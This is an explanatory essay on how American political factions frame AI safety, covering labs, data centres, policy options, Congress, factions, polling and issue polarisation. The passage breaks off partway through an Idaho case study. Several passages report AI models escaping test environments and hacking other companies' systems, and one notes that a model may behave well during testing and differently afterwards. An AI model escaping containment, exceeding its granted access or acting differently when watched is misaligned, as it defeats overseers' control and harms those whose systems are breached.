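# Left and right on AI safety: public ownership, data-centre bans and regulatory capture

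## What is AI safety, and what are parties being asked to do about it?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm at issue here comes mostly from the most advanced systems, through misuse or loss of human control. Researchers raised these concerns first, and by the autumn of 2026 AI safety had become an issue in American party politics. The White House, members of Congress and candidates for office disagreed over whether the government should test AI models, slow or halt their development, or leave the companies alone. The camps in this debate do not match the two parties exactly. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for the US broadcaster NPR, describes many rival voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

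### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how labs produce these weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Staff first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for any particular use. In post-training, the lab refines it, for instance by rewarding good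 answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, the lab adds a chat window, filters and other software to make a product. Labs increasingly build agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, such as browsing the web or writing code, with little supervision.

Pre-training is the main reason labs need such large data centres. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to have them in one place. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips, and it takes more now that models reason at length before they answer. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

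The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

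Buildings of that size are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, so compute is the part of AI that a government, or a county board, can most easily control, though not completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that spread training over several sites, and distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both let developers with fewer resources do more without a giant data centre of their own.

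### What safety advocates fear

The most familiar fear is misuse, where the system works as designed and a person uses it to do harm. Cyberattacks are the best-documented serious case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by February 2026 criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from this. Biological weapons worry people more, but there is much less evidence about that risk. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It is unclear how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would still prevent this.

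Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An incident in July 2026 looks like a small, recoverable version of this. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026), the models got out and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of the models and data sets needed to complete the test. No human directed the attack. Hugging Face detected it and took it apart, largely with its own AI tools.

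People disagree about what to make of such incidents. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, three in July and a fourth in September, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed the July break-ins mainly to operational failures, but after the fourth it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting a model's behaviour to match what people want), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This most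 extreme fear is usually called existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Dinaburg and Hubinger could both be right, since Dinaburg was talking about the break-ins on record and Hubinger about systems that do not exist yet.

AI could concentrate power even if no one uses it criminally and it does not malfunction. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else might gain economic, military or political power that courts, voters and competitors could no longer check. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the conditions that could lead to this, rather than cases of it happening. After New Carlisle, the largest sites on Epoch AI's list in November were Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at about 824. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older large site that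 belongs to SpaceXAI. A handful of companies therefore own or rent the largest data centres. Outsiders know especially little about the models that labs use only internally.

These fears conflict. Someone worried mainly about misuse will want few people to have access to the strongest models, while someone worried about concentrated power will ask who those few people are. A state takeover of the labs might reassure or alarm people, depending on whether they distrust the companies or the state.

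### The policy menu

The proposals on offer run roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Labs agree to let a government body or outside experts examine a model, and may refuse |
| Mandatory testing and reporting | A law obliges labs to test for serious dangers and to report what they find |
| Licensing | A lab needs a government permit before it trains or releases a model above some threshold |
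| Liability | A lab pays damages when its model causes harm of a kind the law covers |
| Pause | Labs stop developing more advanced models for a set time, or until they meet some condition |
| Ban | The law forbids certain systems outright and punishes anyone who builds them |
| Public ownership | The public acquires shares in AI companies, or the state takes the companies over |

The order is approximate. Liability can be light or severe, depending on how much a victim has to prove and how large the damages are. Public ownership comes last because it changes ownership the most, but a public fund with a small stake in a lab might not change the lab's behaviour at all, whereas a ban would.

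American federal policy is near the top of the table. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to share their products with the government for evaluation before a wider release, ABC News reported. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law.

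Members of Congress have asked for much more. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described proposals ranging from mandatory safety testing to a ban. A plan by senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI too capable for humans to control), with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

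Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in a blog post, warning that rogue agents might swarm across the internet and seize control of it within perhaps half a year, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. According to Basu, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded that labs that think the pace is too fast can slow down without Washington forcing their competitors to do the same. The usual reply is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, without reducing the danger. Much of the case for putting any of these measures into law, instead of leaving them to the companies, depends on that reply.

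### Who can make the law

To become federal law in the United States, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100), and then the president signs or vetoes it. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 (MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026). By 22 November they had at least 258 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029.

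Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates how many Republican votes Democrats would need to pass laws despite controlling Congress. Senators can prolong debate on a bill to keep it from a vote, and ending the debate normally takes 60 of them, so Democrats need four Republicans. Trump has vowed to veto their legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. If Democrats finish with 259 House seats, as estimated, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

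In Stevenson's article, Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, said that a bill written to win four Republican senators might be far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough, on paper, for the Senate to override a veto. But voting for a bill is easier than voting to defeat a president of one's own party, and the override would still lack the 31 Republicans it needs in the House. Without Republican help, Democrats can hold hearings, subpoena documents, and refuse to confirm the president's nominees.

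States have done much of the lawmaking on AI. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted, and states had written their own. California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. News outlets reported that it had blocked them, but Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) objected that a president cannot do this by executive order. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a House proposal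 from members of both parties to do so for three years. This matters to people who want strict rules because a weak federal law that preempts strong state laws can leave less regulation in force than before Congress acted.

### What polarisation means

Issue polarisation is a wide or widening gap between the positions that supporters of different parties take on one issue. The size of the gap means little without the level of support in each party. Suppose 76% of one party's voters and 64% of the other's favour mandatory testing of AI models. The gap is 12 percentage points, and most voters in both parties want the tests. If the figures were 56% and 44%, the gap would still be 12 points, but only the first party would have a majority in favour, and a politician in the second party who voted for testing would be going against most of its voters.

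Figures of 76% and 64% are a sign of growing polarisation if both parties stood at 70% two years earlier, but of convergence if they stood at 80% and 50%. The parties' elected representatives may also be much further apart than their voters, or closer together.

Issue polarisation, or disagreement over policy, is different from dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation. People often confuse the two, but voters who want the same tests for AI models can still loathe each other's party.

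Salience is how much attention an issue gets, or how much it weighs with people when they vote. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation over the danger of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. This rise in salience doesn't show whether the gap between the parties widened, narrowed or stayed the same. Finding that out would require a poll asking supporters of each party what they wanted done.

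## How do left and right describe the danger from AI?

Politicians in both parties now warn about AI, but often about different dangers. One worries about chatbots that befriend children, another about a few billionaires owning the technology, and a third about the end of humanity. How they describe the danger largely determines whom they blame and what they want done, so two senators can agree that AI is dangerous and still want incompatible laws.

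The word "safety" hides much of this disagreement because the factions mean different things by it. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) likened it to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support. Gage's guide *The AI Factions* (September 2026 edition) lists four meanings. Researchers worried about advanced AI use the word to mean preventing human extinction, and people who work on AI ethics use it to mean preventing bias and discrimination. Donald Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement uses it to mean protecting children. The tech right takes it to mean regulatory capture in disguise, that is, rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A legislator who promises an "AI safety bill" could therefore please the first three groups, though the first would expect tests for catastrophic risks, the second a ban on discriminatory software,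 and the third limits on chatbots for minors. "Accountability" is also ambiguous, since some people use it for evaluations of AI models and others for antitrust cases and subpoenas.

The edition of 6 November, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), sorts American AI politics into six groups.

| Faction | How Gage describes it |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Sees AI as abundance; thinks regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China |
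| AI Safety | Thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier labs need binding rules now |
| AI Ethics | Has influence but spends nothing on campaigns; competes with the safety camp for regulators' attention |
| AI Populists | Think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology |
| MAGA Populists | Worry about Big Tech; many turned against data centres |
| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills, not campaigns |

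According to the Burnes Center's *Leveraging AI to Promote Fair Elections*, Kate Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations use new technology, and was a founding partner of The Movement Cooperative, which supports more than 600 political and civic groups with data and technology. The guide is more reliable on the left than on the right. It counts the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group allied with the tech right's political network, but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls the alliance a socially conservative AI policy group and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, comparing unconstrained AI to a runaway train.

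Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that populism against institutionalism is a better way to divide the debate than left against right. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), they point out that Trump's order against state AI laws served economic elites at the expense of consumers, which is odd for a populist movement. Both parties have a populist wing that distrusts the AI companies and another wing that is more comfortable with them.

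### The populist left: who owns AI

Gage writes that the populist left, unlike every other faction, starts by asking who has power rather than what AI is. On this view, most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with the way companies are building it.

The organiser and podcast host Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, asks what happens when "a technology doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". Much of the argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on how good AI gets. An employer can use even mediocre AI as an excuse to cut staff and make the remaining jobs worse. If AI is excellent, the firms that own it gain political influence and income that used to go to workers. Either way, ordinary people lose out unless they have some say over who deploys AI and on what terms.

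Surveillance and energy are also concerns. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to close legal loopholes that let brokers collect Americans' data through corporations. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Casar hoped to find common ground on this with libertarian Republicans. Data centres concern even people who never use a chatbot, because they worry about their electricity bills.

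The left blames AI companies and their owners, so its remedies target their power. In Gage's account, organisers treat job loss, deepfakes and surveillance as real harms and also as a way to raise larger demands about wealth. Their main means of pressure is a moratorium on data centres, though some on the left think that is the wrong thing to fight for. Insiders also discuss a "token tax", presumably a levy on the small chunks of text that models process, as a way to get the labs to negotiate. Unions are divided. The building trades want the construction jobs and oppose a moratorium, while two unions of teachers and professors fund one of the populist political committees.

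People in this camp treat existential risk very differently. Senator Bernie Sanders takes it seriously enough to propose, with Casar, the ban on superintelligence described earlier. Other populists dismiss it as advertising for the companies. Gage describes a faction that mostly leaves predictions about AI to others. An earlier cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin tried to make extinction a left-wing subject. Its author's summary, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk*, compares this period to the drafting of a constitution by "unelected techno-capitalists". Friends on the left had replied that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, but the author did not find this reassuring.

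The populist case has a gap, because a publicly owned lab could also lose control of a model. Removing the profit motive would help only if it made the lab slower or more careful, which might not happen if the government were racing a rival state.

### The centre-left: testing and oversight

Centre-left institutionalists worry that companies are releasing a powerful technology before any competent public body has checked it. They blame the absence of rules more than the character of the people running the labs. They want the usual regulatory tools of tests, reports, and an agency with the expertise to understand them. The Thune-Klobuchar plan for mandatory testing is an example of this approach.

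This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require agreement about what AI will become. Someone who thinks extinction is likely and someone who thinks it absurd can both accept that a company should find out whether its model helps people build weapons. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the state's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, described the issue in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* as something constituents had raised. He said that when neighbours feel the effects, "our job is to take action". He didn't treat the whole industry as an enemy, and also wanted to steer private investment in AI towards upgrading the electricity grid.

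This camp still discusses existential risk, but usually calls it "catastrophic risk" and lists it with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new name makes it easier to write laws about the risk. It may also make the danger sound more manageable than the people who first raised it believe it is, since testing a model before release does little if the model can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

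The two wings of the left have to bargain with each other. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, ordered a one-year pause on data centres. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive who had wanted three years, then toured the state to press for more, Axios reported. Other Democrats think the party is already too hostile to technology. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, summarises a report in which Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left tech-industry coalition, accuses Democrats of "faculty lounge populism". Vorland cites polling by David Shor from November 2025 in which seven large technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2. So voters may like the companies they use and dislike the industry in general. The Chamber of Progress has an obvious interest in that reading, but the gap is large.

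For most of 2026 national Democrats avoided taking a side. In September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) said the party had done little to turn public anger into a platform, with the partial exception of data centres. *'F*ck the Consultants'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a complaint that candidates feared attack ads from super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described a party turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry.

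### Is the left "missing out on AI"?

The sharpest criticism of the left is that many of its intellectuals don't believe AI works. Dan Kagan-Kans argued this early in 2026 in the Transformer article that quotes Bores. It cites The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which had all described chatbots as machines that merely recombine or predict text. The writer Cory Doctorow calls them "spicy autocomplete".

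Language models do resemble autocomplete, in that they calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Kagan-Kans objects to calling them "merely" autocomplete. Predicting text well across trillions of cases may require a model to build some representation of the world that the text describes, and post-training goes beyond prediction. Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete argument to the old conservative point that carbon dioxide is only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but irrelevant to whether the gas warms the planet.

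The academic source of the view is largely Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, so no improvement in what models can do would count against the claim. Bender may be right about meaning, but a model doesn't have to understand chemistry in Bender's sense to help someone make a poison, and policy has to deal with what models can do. Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat the slogan have mistaken a position in the philosophy of language for a measurement.

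The article also finds it contradictory to say that bosses are replacing workers with something that can't do the work. That isn't quite a contradiction, since employers do buy bad technology, and firing people is easier than replacing them. But this view of AI leaves the left with little to propose, because if AI is a bubble, you only have to wait for it to burst. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that improvement would stall, weeks before the release of three much stronger models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following July.

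Transformer also gives the sceptics' reasons. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not share the autocomplete view, said the technology sector had damaged its credibility by spending the previous decade fixated on cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said it looks strange when executives say their product might destroy the world and then build it. Researchers who expect fast progress have also tended to leave universities for companies, so people who trust professors more than companies hear mostly from the doubters.

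The technology writer Brian Merchant answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often succeed in opposing data centres, and that the public cheered the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly meant to stop executives using AI against them. He thought left-liberal criticism drove much of this, though the chief executives of AI companies helped by announcing that they intended to automate everyone's job. He suspected that the charge of ignorance was an attempt to change the terms of the debate.

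Merchant and Kagan-Kans mostly answer different questions. Merchant shows that the left's criticisms of AI are popular, and Kagan-Kans argues that some of the left's beliefs about the technology are false. The left can be winning public support while being wrong about how fast AI is improving. Kagan-Kans also exempts many politicians, including Senator Sanders and Bores, from this criticism, which applies best to magazines, academics and social media.

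Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sides with the left's critics in *The Critics are Right*. Bracy argues that whether AI reaches human-level intelligence matters little politically, because AI is already changing people's lives. In Bracy's view, the left's real weakness is that it talks about governance frameworks and "surveillance capitalism" when people are asking what it means to be human if a machine can imitate them. Bracy thinks the right has been answering that question for years. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* was harsher, likening left-wing talk about AI to "irritable mental gestures" in search of a theme.

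### The populist and religious right: family, work and dignity

The American Conservative divides the right into three camps on AI and calls the most worried the Skeptics. They tend to come from religious and populist circles, and they fear for children, local communities and workers. Many remember what globalisation did to manufacturing towns. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known of them in Congress. Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, the governors of Florida and Utah, have voiced similar concerns. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, says rich technologists want to impose "technofeudalism".

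Hawley's camp sounds much like the populist left about who is to blame, but it wants to protect different things. Hawley says AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Worth is a moral idea here, and higher unemployment benefits wouldn't restore it. The camp also sees a chatbot that poses as a child's friend as an intrusion into the family, which no amount of competition between chatbot companies would fix.

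Pope Leo XIV made the most authoritative statement of this view in a May 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of guidance to the Catholic Church. New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo's New Doctrine on AI* (2026) reports that the pope called AI "a valuable tool" but said that a technology built and governed by a small elite cannot serve the common good. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic who once worked in Silicon Valley, had read only parts of the encyclical but said it sounded "very profound", according to the Herald-Star (2026). Another conservative, McCarthy (2026), complained in *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI* that the letter embraced a broadly liberal and internationalist agenda, including on global warming, and so would not persuade the Trump voters whose support any regulation needs.

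The usual remedies are limits on children's access to chatbots, liability for companies, restrictions on data centres, and freedom for states to write their own laws. Social conservatives have openly opposed the White House on that last point. David Sacks defended Trump's order against state laws as a way to stop Democratic states like Colorado from burdening the industry with "woke ideology". The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, called that explanation a canard in *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* (2026).

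The camp has less to offer on jobs. The American Conservative concedes that its labour proposals are vague, because serious ones raise uncomfortable questions for Republicans. The camp also struggles to be heard. Humans First, a group with roots in the Tea Party movement, organised protests against data centres in the summer of 2026 and said it spoke for Trump's base. Conservative outlets disowned it, critics called it a front for the left, and a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

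Extinction is usually a side argument for the Skeptics, but they can express the worry about loss of control in their own terms fairly easily. *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* describes a fully automated country that flourishes economically and politically while none of its people benefit. A nationalist, who thinks a country exists for a particular people, would see that as a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Littlejohn's remark that the technology's own builders "can't tell us where this is going" is also close to what safety researchers say.

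### The tech right: growth, China and overregulation

The tech right mainly fears that America will have too little AI, or get it too late. It expects AI to bring cures for diseases, fusion power and much faster economic growth, so it believes delay would harm people, even if no one can identify them. The investor Marc Andreessen calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation". The tech right also worries about losing the race with China. Sacks has said that the United States must "do everything we can to help our companies win", which includes removing red tape and building the most AI infrastructure.

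On this view, the fault lies with regulators, states that want their own laws, and people who frighten the public. Censorship is another complaint. Many on the right, as Leicht notes in *AI & Jobs*, still remember what they saw as years of "woke" rule over online platforms, and Sacks's attack on Colorado drew on that memory. The proposed remedy is a single permissive federal framework that overrides state laws.

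This camp mostly dismisses existential risk but takes AI seriously. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* quotes Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which attributed worries about "risk management" and "trust and safety" to a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works at OpenAI, is more measured. He does not think AI poses a strong risk to human civilisation, but has described it as a train that can lay down its own tracks. Ball and the safety researchers agree about how powerful AI is becoming, and both disagree with the n+1 writers about this.

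The case assumes that fewer rules keep America ahead and that being ahead keeps it safe. The second assumption fails if the danger is loss of control, because being first to build a system it can't control would not make a country safe. The camp's allies also disagree about what the race requires. Sacks and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose such sales.

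Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. The American Conservative describes them as generically pro-business and not very interested in AI, and says they usually side with the tech right while making minor concessions, such as asking companies to pay more for the power their data centres use. They don't support the stricter data-centre bills. Trump has often sided with the tech right in public, posting that data centres produce "LIQUID GOLD", but the magazine thinks these views could change. Leicht argues that turning outright against AI would hurt the party by breaking up the alliance between the tech right and the MAGA movement.

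### What supporters say and which messages they like

Two researchers on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning tried to compare how ordinary supporters of the left and right talk about AI. They used the social network Bluesky to represent the left and Truth Social to represent the right, and collected posts with AI-related keywords, about 500,000 from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social. OpenAI's GPT-5 model extracted about 34,000 claims from 20,000 posts, half from each network. The researchers then grouped similar claims and found 30 topics that both networks discussed, covering 3,460 posts. GPT-5 identified 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement on these topics. Those totals mean little, since some points repeat each other and the model sometimes took jokes literally.

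The headline figure is doubtful too. The write-up gave the share of "very negative" claims as 64% on Bluesky and 15% on Truth Social. A reader objected that the chart seemed to show Bluesky at 64% "somewhat negative" and only 15% "very negative", with a larger very negative share on Truth Social. The near absence of enthusiasm on Bluesky holds up better. Even a search by hand found hardly any posts there that clearly described AI as a force for good, while Truth Social had plenty. However, the Truth Social sample was small, and the researchers filtered the two sets differently. People who left Twitter for political reasons are also a poor guide to voters in general.

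The Institute for Family Studies tested political messages on a much better sample. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. *Utah Poll* (Toscano and Bailey) dates the survey to December 2025. Respondents read quotations from five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names. The institute had publicly warned against preemption, so it is not neutral, but Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could. Some respondents even complained that the survey favoured the industry.

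Pope Leo's statement was the most popular, with 60% of American voters agreeing that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Hawley's attack on AI as an enemy of the working man came second, with 44%. Fewer voters agreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on scientific progress (38% agreed, 18% disagreed), Sacks on helping American companies win (35% and 21%), or Andreessen on AI as perhaps civilisation's best creation (32% and 31%).

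Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and even Andreessen could probably agree with the pope's statement, so its lead is less informative than Hawley's result. Hawley's statement was a harsh accusation and still drew more agreement than any of the three optimistic ones. In a later Economist/YouGov survey, reported in OSV News' *Poll*, 61% agreed with the pope that aspects of AI can do good as long as human dignity is protected, which suggests that people want protection more than they want to reject AI.

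The test has two large omissions. It quoted no one from the American left, so it can't show whether Hawley's version of the case against rich elites works better than Senator Sanders's. With the names removed, many respondents might not have known which one they were reading. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction or loss of control either. The closest was a separate question about when AI companies should be liable, where Toscano and Stone found that 69% would hold a company liable if its system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if its chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide.

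## How does a new issue become partisan, and has AI followed that path?

People who agreed with Hawley in the Institute for Family Studies survey did not know the words were his. Outside a survey, people usually know who is speaking, and the name can matter more than the words. Political scientists call this kind of signal a party cue, because it tells a party's supporters which position is theirs. An issue becomes partisan when leaders of the two parties give opposite cues on it and their supporters follow. Older research explains fairly well why supporters follow, but it is harder to explain why leaders split over a new issue on which neither party has a record.

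### How voters learn which side is theirs

The standard account is *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986). Politicians take different positions first. Voters then have to notice that the parties differ, and care enough for the difference to change how they feel about the parties. Only then do people switch parties over the issue or choose their first party because of it, and most issues never get this far.

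Racial desegregation divided the parties in Congress before it divided voters. In congressional votes just after 1945, Republicans were the more liberal party on race. Democrats began moving in that direction after the 1958 elections, and by 1980 the parties had swapped places. When a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, about 56% saw no difference, and the rest divided almost evenly between the parties. Voters could not reliably tell the parties apart on race until about 1964, when people with strong views on race first began to prefer the party that shared them. If AI follows the same sequence, Congress will divide some years before the public does, so the agreement that polls find between the two parties' voters may not last.

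Saunders, a political scientist, thinks this account overstates leaders' influence. He and Alan Abramowitz have argued since 1998 that many voters already held consistent views and moved to the party that matched them once party leaders made the choice clear. If leaders drive the process, AI will become whatever kind of issue they make it, but if voters do, their existing commitments on technology, jobs and regulation will decide where they end up, whoever runs AI policy. In both cases, voters need to see a difference between the parties' leaders.

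An experiment on other issues shows how much that difference can matter. In 2011, for *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus gave 646 Americans who supported or leaned towards a party short texts about offshore oil drilling and an immigration bill. Each text had one argument for the policy and one against. The researchers had already tested the arguments on other people to see which seemed strong.

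One version of the experiment paired a strong argument for drilling (cheaper petrol and more jobs) with a weak one against it (overworked regulators). Democrats who read these arguments with no mention of parties became nearly 19% more supportive of drilling than a control group that had read nothing. A second group was also told that Republicans in Congress tended to favour drilling and Democrats to oppose it, but that the parties were not far apart. Their support still rose by 15%. A third group read the same arguments and party positions, but was told that the parties were far apart and that most members stuck with their own side. Their support fell by almost 13%, so changing only the description of the conflict moved opinion by 28 points. Being told the parties were polarised also made people more confident in their opinions, even though the arguments had influenced those opinions less.

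Respondents answered straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The researchers also chose issues on which they expected opinions to be unsettled, though that makes the result more relevant to AI. The party label beat the better argument only when the parties were both far apart and internally united, which is how Druckman and colleagues define polarisation among leaders. For AI, disagreement within a party therefore matters as much as distance between the parties.

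### Why it matters which issue AI resembles

Voters also have long-standing ideas about which party handles particular issues well. Political scientists call this issue ownership. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, studied presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 and found that candidates emphasised different problems, and that the results followed the problems voters were worried about. The theory is that candidates talk about the subjects on which their party has the better reputation, hoping voters will choose on those grounds. Green and Jennings point out that candidates cannot fully control what a campaign is about, because rivals, the media and events also shape it.

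Americans tend to trust Democrats more on the environment, healthcare, poverty and Social Security, and Republicans more on crime, national defence and terrorism, according to the London School of Economics' blog (LSE, 2022). AI is relevant to nearly all of these issues. A bill on AI in policing, for example, is also about crime, which legislators will have thought about even if they have never thought about AI.

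Egan (2013) found in *Partisan Priorities* that parties in power give the issues they own priority in laws and spending, but neither perform better on those issues nor offer more popular policies. They also tend to be especially rigid on these issues, and so ignore what citizens want. If one party came to own AI safety, it would probably give the subject more attention and leave less room for compromise.

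### The four triggers

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was new enough that most politicians had no party line to follow. They identified four "partisan triggers", choices that can set off existing party conflicts or avoid them.

A bill can become partisan through the way its supporters define the problem, the policy tool they choose, and the groups that take part in the debate. Legislators have no habitual response to software whose workings nobody can inspect, which is a fairly new problem, but racial discrimination by software is a new form of a problem the parties already disagree about. Requiring companies to tell people when they are using AI costs little, while a new regulator or mandatory reporting raises the usual arguments about the size of government. When civil rights groups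 and business associations oppose each other at a hearing, legislators recognise the division, and most will know which side they are on.

The last trigger is the established policy field the bill ends up in, such as criminal justice, insurance or education. Each field, which political scientists call a policy subsystem, has its own lobby groups, preferred solutions and party loyalties, and a bill placed there tends to inherit them. The triggers therefore reinforce each other. If a legislator describes hiring software as a discrimination problem, civil rights groups and employers will get involved, someone will propose collecting data on race, and the debate will soon resemble earlier ones about race and business.

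But AI has no obvious field of its own, so a bill's supporters have some choice. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping": supporters look for the field where a proposal has the best chance, and describe the problem, choose the tools and recruit allies to fit that field. This changes what people think the bill is about, whereas the better-known "venue shopping" means choosing an institution, such as a court or a different committee.

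### How Idaho passed an AI law unanimously

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment, in which software helps decide who can go free before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Republicans dominated the legislature. The bill's first version required proof that the tools were free of bias.

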